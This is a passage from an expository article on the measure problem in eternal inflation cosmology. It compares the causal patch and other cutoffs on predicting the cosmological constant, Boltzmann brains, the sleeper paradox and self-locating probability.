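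Salem identified one way the calculation could be wrong. Galaxies merge and collide more often in universes with a smaller or negative cosmological constant, and this might disrupt planetary systems or keep restarting star formation. If so, many of the galaxies counted might have no observers. Salem did not model this in detail, but he did repeat the calculation without any universe whose constant is below minus a quarter of ours. Even then, 99.4% of observers would measure a lower value than we do.

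One unlikely measurement does not refute a theory, and Salem accepted that some physicists might treat this one as a fluke. It is fairer to compare the probabilities that the two measures assign to the value we observe. The scale-factor cutoff assigns it about 32 times the probability that the causal patch does. Someone who had considered the two measures equally plausible should now be about 97% confident in the scale-factor cutoff, if these were the only options and this were the only evidence.

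### Patch or diamond?

Using the diamond reduces the problem, but Salem called its definition ad hoc. Starting the diamond at the end of inflation keeps the entropy released at that moment from dominating the count. The black-hole argument doesn't justify this restriction, because it concerns regions that can never send us a signal, and we receive signals from outside the diamond whenever we observe the microwave background.

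Bousso and Leichenauer (2009), in *Predictions from Star Formation in the Multiverse*, tested both regions with a more detailed model of how stars form. They counted observers in three ways. One used the entropy of starlit dust, and the other two assumed that observers appear 5 or 10 billion years after stars do. With the patch and the 10-billion-year delay, they confirmed Salem's result, finding that 99.7% of observers would measure a lower cosmological constant than we do. Our value was outside the central 95% of the patch's distribution for all three ways of counting.

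The diamond did better, but negative values were still 12 to 25 times as likely as positive ones, which puts the chance of seeing a positive constant between 4% and 8%. When the constant is negative, the diamond contains the most matter about 4.6 times later, relative to t_Λ. It can therefore include the same generation of stars with a constant about 21 times larger in magnitude, and correspondingly more vacua have constants of that magnitude.

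Bousso and Leichenauer defended their starting point by noting that no matter existed before the end of inflation, and they suggested that the diamond might approximate a more general rule. The diamond fits better than the causal patch but has weaker theoretical support, because the proof of equivalence with light-cone time applies to the patch.

### Varying other properties of the universe

If the cosmological constant varies between vacua, other quantities probably do too, and a measure could fail when they vary together. Cline, Frey and Holder applied the causal entropic principle to universes that differed in both the constant and the size of the early density perturbations. Bozek, Albrecht and Phillips varied the constant together with the curvature of space. Both groups considered only positive constants in these calculations. Bousso and Leichenauer object that both used a formula for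 star formation fitted to the first 13.7 billion years of our own universe. In other universes, the formula can predict that stars form at a constant rate forever, because it ignores the limited supply of gas.

Bousso and Leichenauer varied all three quantities at once. With the diamond, the observed values were within the central 95% of nearly all the distributions they calculated, and within the central 99.7% of the rest. The cases outside the 95% range came from letting the perturbations vary while also allowing negative cosmological constants.

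Doubling the density perturbations allows galaxies to form with a cosmological constant eight times larger, so weighting by observers per baryon tends to push both quantities far above their observed values. This mostly doesn't happen with the causal diamond, because galaxy formation doesn't limit the constant there. When Bousso and Leichenauer held the constant at its observed value and counted observers by entropy in the diamond, the most likely size for the perturbations was the observed one. Larger perturbations make stars form earlier, when the microwave background is hotter, so the dust is warmer and emits fewer photons. When they let the constant vary too, the observed size was no longer the most likely, though for positive constants it stayed well within the central 95% of the distribution. The other combinations of region and observer did not produce a peak at the observed size even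 with the constant fixed. Every result also depends on a guess about how common each perturbation size is among vacua, and Bousso and Leichenauer describe theirs as the most optimistic of the reasonable ones.

Curvature caused a worse problem for the patch. When the constant is negative and curvature dominates before vacuum energy does, the amount of matter in the patch grows as 1/Λ². The prior for each factor of ten is proportional to |Λ|, so the probability grows as 1/|Λ|. Each tenfold reduction in |Λ| is ten times more likely, down to the smallest value in the landscape. The problem is much milder for positive constants, because the probability levels off instead of growing.

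If there are vacua with observers and cosmological constants far smaller than ours, the causal patch measure predicts that we should be in one with a tiny negative constant. Bousso and Leichenauer say this would rule the measure out. It could survive if our constant is close to the smallest available, or if inflation almost always lasts long enough to make curvature negligible. The remaining option is to stop applying the measure to vacua with negative energy.

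### Coincidence without assumptions about life

The strongest later argument for the patch concerns only positive cosmological constants. In *A geometric solution to the coincidence problem* (2010), Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues tried to explain why we live near the time when vacuum energy begins to dominate. They assumed only that observers are made of matter or radiation, not that they need galaxies or produce entropy. They left open what physically happens to objects whose paths the cutoff interrupts, which raises the question of whether time can end.

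We can ignore curvature for now and consider observers who live at some time t_obs. If t_Λ is later than t_obs, the patch contains an amount of matter proportional to t_Λ, while the prior for each factor of ten in t_Λ falls as 1/t_Λ². The product is proportional to 1/t_Λ, which favours early vacuum domination. But if t_Λ is earlier than t_obs, expansion has emptied the patch by t_obs, and the probability falls exponentially. The most likely case is therefore t_Λ ≈ t_obs. In our universe, the two times are within about 20% of each other.

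Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010) acknowledge in *Geometric origin of coincidences and hierarchies in the landscape* that the patch no longer predicts this coincidence for observers at a fixed time once curvature can vary. Universes in which curvature comes to dominate at about t_obs are equally likely across a wide range of smaller cosmological constants. To recover the coincidence, Bousso and colleagues assume that the number of observers per unit of mass, averaged over many vacua, grows faster than linearly with time. Most observers then live as late as possible, in vacua with the smallest constants.

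They give two reasons to expect such growth. At later times, evolution has had longer to build complex things, and the same energy can be divided among more particles. These reasons make growth plausible but don't establish its rate. If it were slower, the causal patch measure would predict that most observers live long before vacuum energy matters, contrary to what we see.

If the assumption holds, the size of the cosmological constant depends on the number of vacua. With N vacua spread evenly, the smallest positive constant is about 1/N, so the observed value implies about 10¹²³ reachable vacua that contain observers. This is compatible with string theory's estimated total of 10⁵⁰⁰, but it doesn't test the prediction because nobody can yet count the vacua with observers.

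The argument fails for negative constants. In *Geometric origin*, Bousso and colleagues find that the odds against seeing a positive constant are at least roughly the longest available t_Λ divided by the earliest time curvature can dominate and still allow observers. If observers could still exist when curvature dominates at a thousandth of our t_Λ, the odds against a positive constant would be at least 1,000 to 1. They conclude that the patch "cannot be applied in regions with nonpositive cosmological constant".

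The restriction to vacua with a positive cosmological constant has some independent support, because the boundary argument for light-cone time is also weak for the other vacua. But with this restriction, the measure cannot predict what fraction of observers should see a positive constant. It therefore leaves the sign unexplained, and its successes are conditional on the sign being positive.

Rival measures also have trouble here. The fat geodesic, a close relative of the scale-factor cutoff, fails for negative constants as well when Bousso and colleagues let curvature vary. For positive constants, it explains the observed timescales only if the number of observers per unit of mass grows faster than the fourth power of time, a much stronger assumption than the patch requires. Salem's 32-fold advantage for the scale-factor cutoff comes from universes that match ours except in the constant,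 and it may disappear once other properties vary.

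## What it implies about which observers we are

The count of observers that a measure uses to predict the cosmological constant also determines what kind of observer we should expect to be. A measure fails if it implies that almost no observers are like us.

### Boltzmann brains

Space with a positive cosmological constant never becomes perfectly cold because its horizon gives off faint radiation. Very rarely, random fluctuations assemble complicated things, including observers with false memories of an ordinary past, called Boltzmann brains. Ordinary observers need stars, which burn out, but Boltzmann brains can keep forming for as long as the vacuum lasts.

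Freivogel and Lippert (2008), in *Evidence for a bound on the lifetime of de Sitter space*, calculated how far Earths formed by chance could outnumber ordinary ones within one causal patch. A copy of the whole Earth would take about exp(10⁹²) times ten billion years to form by chance in our vacuum, but as far as they knew, our vacuum might last exp(10¹²³) times ten billion years. If it did, the patch would contain about exp(10¹²³) accidental Earths and only about 10²² ordinary ones.

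A measure that gives this result makes our observations extremely improbable. Small fluctuations are by far the most common, so a typical Boltzmann brain floats alone in empty space and sees no stars. A tiny fraction have experiences exactly like ours, but even these would outnumber ordinary people. Anyone who concluded from astronomical data that they were a Boltzmann brain would have to distrust that data. Boddy and Carroll (2013), in *Can the Higgs Boson Save Us*, call such a theory "cognitively unstable", because it cannot be both true and justified by evidence.

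The causal patch measure avoids the Boltzmann brain problem only if vacua decay before such brains form. The expected number of brains is roughly the vacuum's lifetime divided by the time a brain takes to form. Both times are exponentials of huge numbers, so their ratio is nearly always either practically zero or enormous. For vacua whose particle physics makes brains fairly easy to form, Freivogel and Lippert estimate the formation time at exp(10⁴⁰) expansion times (an expansion time in our vacuum is on the order of ten billion years). Their uncertainty range runs from exp(10²⁰) to exp(10⁶⁰), mostly because nobody knows how small an observer can be.

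They then examined one family of string theory vacua and found that none lasts longer than about exp(10²²) expansion times. This limit is far shorter than the central estimate of the time a brain takes to form, but longer than the lowest estimate. Other families might contain longer-lived vacua.

Fast decay may not be enough to keep Boltzmann brains from dominating, because Boddy and Carroll found that the result also depends on which vacuum ours decays into. They studied a simplified universe with no early inflation and only one other vacuum, which the Higgs field (the field that gives particles mass) might reach by tunnelling. If that vacuum has negative energy, the new bubble collapses and the worldline ends, so brains don't dominate the patch as long as decay is faster than brain formation. If the energy is zero, the worldline continues forever and its patch includes an infinite volume,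 where brains dominate. If the energy is positive, space tunnels back and forth between the two vacua indefinitely, and brains also dominate.

The particle masses known in 2013 favoured the kind of instability that the patch measure needs, but only at about two standard deviations. In the same simplified universe, the scale-factor cutoff avoids Boltzmann brains only if our vacuum decays within roughly the present age of the universe, so the patch measure does better on this test. It avoids them by relying on negative-energy vacua, which Bousso and his co-authors excluded when they predicted the cosmological constant. The two uses are consistent because worldlines only have to end in those vacua, and this doesn't require counting observers there.

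Olum, Upadhyay and Vilenkin (2021), in *Black holes and up-tunneling suppress Boltzmann brains*, argue that decay always outpaces brain formation, provided that the lightest possible brain weighs more than the Planck mass, about 2 × 10⁻⁵ grams. Fluctuations can produce black holes as well as brains. The rate for an object of mass M is proportional to

exp(−M/T)

where T is the temperature of the horizon. The smallest black holes have about the Planck mass. A one-kilogram brain is some 50 million times heavier, which makes the exponent 50 million times larger, so black holes form incomparably more often. Each one swallows some of the worldlines around it, which removes them from the vacuum just as decay would.

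The condition holds for human brains and for every computer anyone has built. It could fail if a much lighter device could simulate a person's thoughts. Olum and colleagues worked out the argument for the scale-factor cutoff. They consider the causal patch already ruled out because it predicts a negative cosmological constant. The mechanism should also apply to the patch, since a worldline that falls into a black hole ends there, but their paper does not include that calculation.

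### Observers who are too young

Typical observers under the proper-time cutoff live too early, unlike Boltzmann brains, which live too late. This problem, called the youngness paradox, ruled out the cutoff. It is so severe that most observers would be "Boltzmann babies", which fluctuate into existence while their universe is still far too hot for life. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* cites cosmologist Max Tegmark's estimate that the chance of measuring a microwave background below 3 degrees, as we do, would be 10 to the power of −10⁵⁶.

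The causal patch has no bias of this size, because it follows one worldline and pockets that form elsewhere don't add to its count. But every geometric cutoff favours early events to some extent, and a thought experiment by Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin shows the strange consequences.

### The sleepers

An experimenter tosses a fair coin and puts a volunteer to sleep, for a short time if it lands heads and a long time if it lands tails. The volunteer wakes not knowing how long the sleep lasted. Since the coin is fair, the probability of a short sleep seems to be one half, but counting the people who wake before a cutoff gives a different answer.

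Suppose the number of volunteers who go to sleep doubles every hour, from two at hour 1 to 1,024 at hour 10. Half of each group sleeps for one hour and the other half for four. A global cutoff falls just after hour 10.

| | One-hour sleep | Four-hour sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Went to sleep | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Woke before the cutoff | 511 | 63 |
| Still asleep at the cutoff | 512 | 960 |

Of the 574 people who woke, 89% had slept for one hour. Moving the cutoff later does not restore even odds. The probability that someone who woke had slept for one hour approaches Z/(Z + 1), where Z is the factor by which the population grows during the difference between the two sleeps. Here Z is 2³ = 8, so the probability approaches 8/9.

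With the causal patch, observers drop out of the count when expansion carries them across the edge. Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010), in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, calculated how soon this happens. In coordinates that expand along with the galaxies, the distance from the worldline to the edge at time τ is

χ(τ) = ∫ dτ′ / a(τ′), integrated from τ to infinity

where a measures how much the universe has stretched. This distance shrinks as time passes, so the edge sweeps inward past one galaxy after another. Half of the observers now in the patch will be outside it within 3.7 billion years, and the expected wait is 5.3 billion years.

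If 200 of these observers took part today, and the long sleep lasted 3.7 billion years, about 100 would wake inside the patch after a short sleep and 50 after a long one, so anyone who woke should be two-thirds confident that their sleep was short.

### Does time end at the cutoff?

Bousso and colleagues conclude that time can end, with a 50% chance that it will end for us within 3.7 billion years. They argue that probabilities should change only when someone learns something. If time can end, the volunteer learns on waking that it did not end during the sleep, which is more likely if the sleep was short. If every sleeper wakes, the volunteer learns nothing by waking, and the odds of a short or long sleep should still be even.

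An obvious objection is that the interrupted lives are an artefact of where the counting stops. In reply, Bousso and colleagues imagine two civilisations in which people normally live for exactly one hour. In one, births eventually stop and everyone completes their hour. In the other, a comet kills everybody at once. A census taken before either event looks the same in both, and only the full history shows whether some lives really end early. In eternal inflation, the full history is infinite, so proportions within it are undefined, which is why physicists needed a cutoff. Bousso and colleagues therefore treat the region inside the cutoff as the full history.

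Bousso and colleagues' conclusion depends on three assumptions: the universe inflates eternally, a purely geometric rule selects the finite region that defines probabilities, and probabilities are relative frequencies within that region. The second is the easiest to deny in principle. A cutoff could bend around material objects so that it interrupted nobody, although they doubt that any well-defined rule would do this. Switching to the scale-factor cutoff would not avoid the conclusion, because it still gives a 50% chance of reaching the cutoff within 3.3 billion years.

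Bousso and colleagues also argue that the patch's success with the cosmological constant depends on leaving the same observers out of the count. Two generations could have equal numbers of observers per unit of mass, with one living at t_Λ, when vacuum energy takes over, and the other when the universe is ten times as old. Between those times, the patch loses all but a few trillionths of its matter. The measure predicts that we should live near t_Λ only because it leaves out nearly all of the second generation. In their view, time has ended for the missing observers. The prediction requires leaving these observers out of the count, but that alone does not show that they stop existing.

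They suggest a less drastic interpretation for the causal patch. To someone who stays outside a black hole, an object that falls in heats up and merges with the horizon. Observers who reach the edge of the patch might do the same. Nobody could watch this happen to someone else, because an observer would cross the cutoff before any signal of it arrived. But according to general relativity, someone who falls into a large black hole notices nothing at the horizon, so it would be a radical change if we could feel ourselves being heated there.

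### Time-delay bias

Guth and Vanchurin reply that a cutoff can give these odds without anything ending. They first define the whole universe as a grid that grows forever by fixed rules, much as mathematicians define the whole numbers by saying that each has a successor. They introduce a cutoff only for counting, and remove it by extending the count to infinitely late times. For any limit N, half of the whole numbers up to N exceed N when doubled, but every whole number can still be doubled. Similarly, wherever the cutoff is placed, some lives extend past it without ending there.

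They explain the sleeper example above by what they call time-delay bias. In a growing population, quick results are over-represented among those arriving at any moment. At hour 10, 256 people wake from one-hour sleeps and only 32 from four-hour sleeps. Every long sleeper eventually wakes, but those waking at hour 10 come from an earlier, smaller group. If the experimenter puts everyone back to sleep and wakes them five hours after their coin toss, the probability returns to one half.

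The biased odds are also fair betting odds. Suppose each person waking at hour 10 wins $1 if the sleep was short and loses $8 if it was long. The winners gain $256 in total and the losers lose $256, so the group breaks even. This shows the probabilities are consistent, but not that they are correct. Guth and Vanchurin say they know of no physical mechanism that would make this way of counting correct. If time really ended, the universe would be finite and ordinary counting would be enough.

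Their argument covers only global cutoffs, which recede without limit, whereas the causal patch has a definite edge. Defenders of the patch could borrow the argument through light-cone time, a global cutoff that gives the same probabilities as the patch if the patch starts in the right vacuum. But they would then have to accept that the universe beyond the patch is real, which the black-hole argument for the patch is a reason to doubt. A physicist who uses the patch only as a convenient way to calculate can say that time continues, but one who thinks physics should describe nothing outside the patch will find it much harder to avoid Bousso's conclusion.

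### A law of nature or a way of reasoning?

The dispute over the sleepers is partly about what a measure is. Tegmark has written of a correct measure "that nature subscribes to", as if it were a law to be discovered. The philosophers Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, see no need for such a law. They treat a measure as part of a rational prior, the degrees of belief someone should have before considering any evidence, including beliefs about who and where they are.

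Dorr and Arntzenius give the example of a 21-room hotel that you and 20 friends have filled. You remember only that either 20 of the rooms are red or just one is. You pick a room at random and find that it is red. Someone was certain to be in a red room either way, but you were 20 times more likely to be in one if 20 rooms are red, so your finding favours that possibility by 20 to 1. For finite universes, they generalise this into the principle that the prior probability of being a certain kind of observer should equal the expected share of all observers' time that this kind takes up.

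In an infinite universe, there may be several simple ways to define that share, and they recommend averaging them. If μᵢ(F) is the share that measure i gives to observers of kind F, then

P(I am F) = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ(F)

where simpler measures generally get larger weights wᵢ. Evidence then separates the good measures from the bad. Suppose the proper-time cutoff and the causal patch start with equal weights, and our observations have a probability of 1 in 100 under the patch and practically zero under proper time. Once we take those observations into account, the patch has practically all the weight. The failure of one measure is therefore no reason to reject eternal inflation, which would be in trouble only if every reasonably simple measure failed.

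On this account, the causal cutoff competes with other measures on simplicity and fit. Using it does not require believing that the rest of the universe is unreal. The account also removes the need to say that time ends for the sleepers. A person's beliefs at any moment come from the prior and the evidence then available, so the odds can change on waking even if the sleeper has learned nothing new about the world.

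### Indifference and its critics

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, defend a more specific rule, which they call self-locating indifference. An observer should calculate probabilities as if drawn at random from everyone in the same subjective state, meaning everyone who believes exactly the same things about themselves and their surroundings. The draw covers every universe a theory allows, weighted by its probability, so a universe with more such observers gets more weight.

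James Hartle and Mark Srednicki objected that no physical process selected us at random, and that reasoning as if one had is a "selection fallacy". Azhar and colleagues answer with a thought experiment about clones. Someone makes five copies of a sleeping person and numbers them in order of creation. Each copy also gets a second number from 1 to 5 by a random draw. Only the second number is random, but a clone who saw both without labels could not tell which was which. Suppose the cloning is repeated 100 times, and each time every clone bets on one of the numbers, losing $1 for a wrong guess and winning $10 for a right one. About 99.77% of the final clones make a net profit, whichever number they bet on.

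They add that without such a rule, a theory's defenders could explain away almost any result by saying that we are exceptions. But they set the measure problem aside and expect their rule to apply to infinite universes once someone supplies a measure. Their argument supports the assumption of typicality behind Bousso's predictions, but it does not favour a causal cutoff over any other.

Azhar and colleagues' rule and Dorr and Arntzenius's principle give different answers if the causal patch is literally all that exists. Different possible patches are then different possible worlds rather than different places in one world. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the patch has a 90% chance of containing one observer in the first vacuum and a 10% chance of containing 27 in the second, and that all these observers are in the same subjective state. Azhar and colleagues' rule gives the second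 vacuum a probability of 75%, as Bousso's recipe does. Dorr and Arntzenius's principle gives it 10%, because physical chance determines the probability of each world and the shares of observers matter only within a world. If they are right and the universe literally ends at the patch's edge, that would undermine the weighting by number of observers, on which the prediction of the cosmological constant depends.

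Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, denies that reason requires any such rule. Someone who wakes without a clock is uncertain about the time, but a physical process determined when they woke, and their beliefs can reflect what they know about that process. Adlam contrasts this with pure self-locating uncertainty, in which all the candidates exist in the same world and nothing in their experience distinguishes them. For example, a man who learns that he has been perfectly duplicated cannot tell which of the two he is. No process placed him in one body rather than the other, so his probabilities have no such process to reflect. Adlam argues that any consistent assignment is therefore as rational as any other, and that betting odds only express what the bettor wants. By that reasoning, the clones' success matters only to someone who wants as many clones as possible to win.

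Adlam counts a whole multiverse as one world, so beliefs about which universe we are in are purely self-locating. If Adlam is right, we don't have to weight observers by the causal patch or any other cutoff. The patch's success with the cosmological constant would then be only weak evidence for it, and an excess of Boltzmann brains only weak evidence against it. A serious drawback of this view is that it brings back Bostrom's problem of how any measurement could favour one theory of a very large universe over another.

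Taking the causal patch literally would partly avoid Adlam's objection. If only one patch exists, and other quantum histories are unrealised possibilities, then the vacua it enters are determined by ordinary chance. The prior probabilities in Bousso's recipe would describe a physical process, and only the weighting by observers would remain open to the objection.
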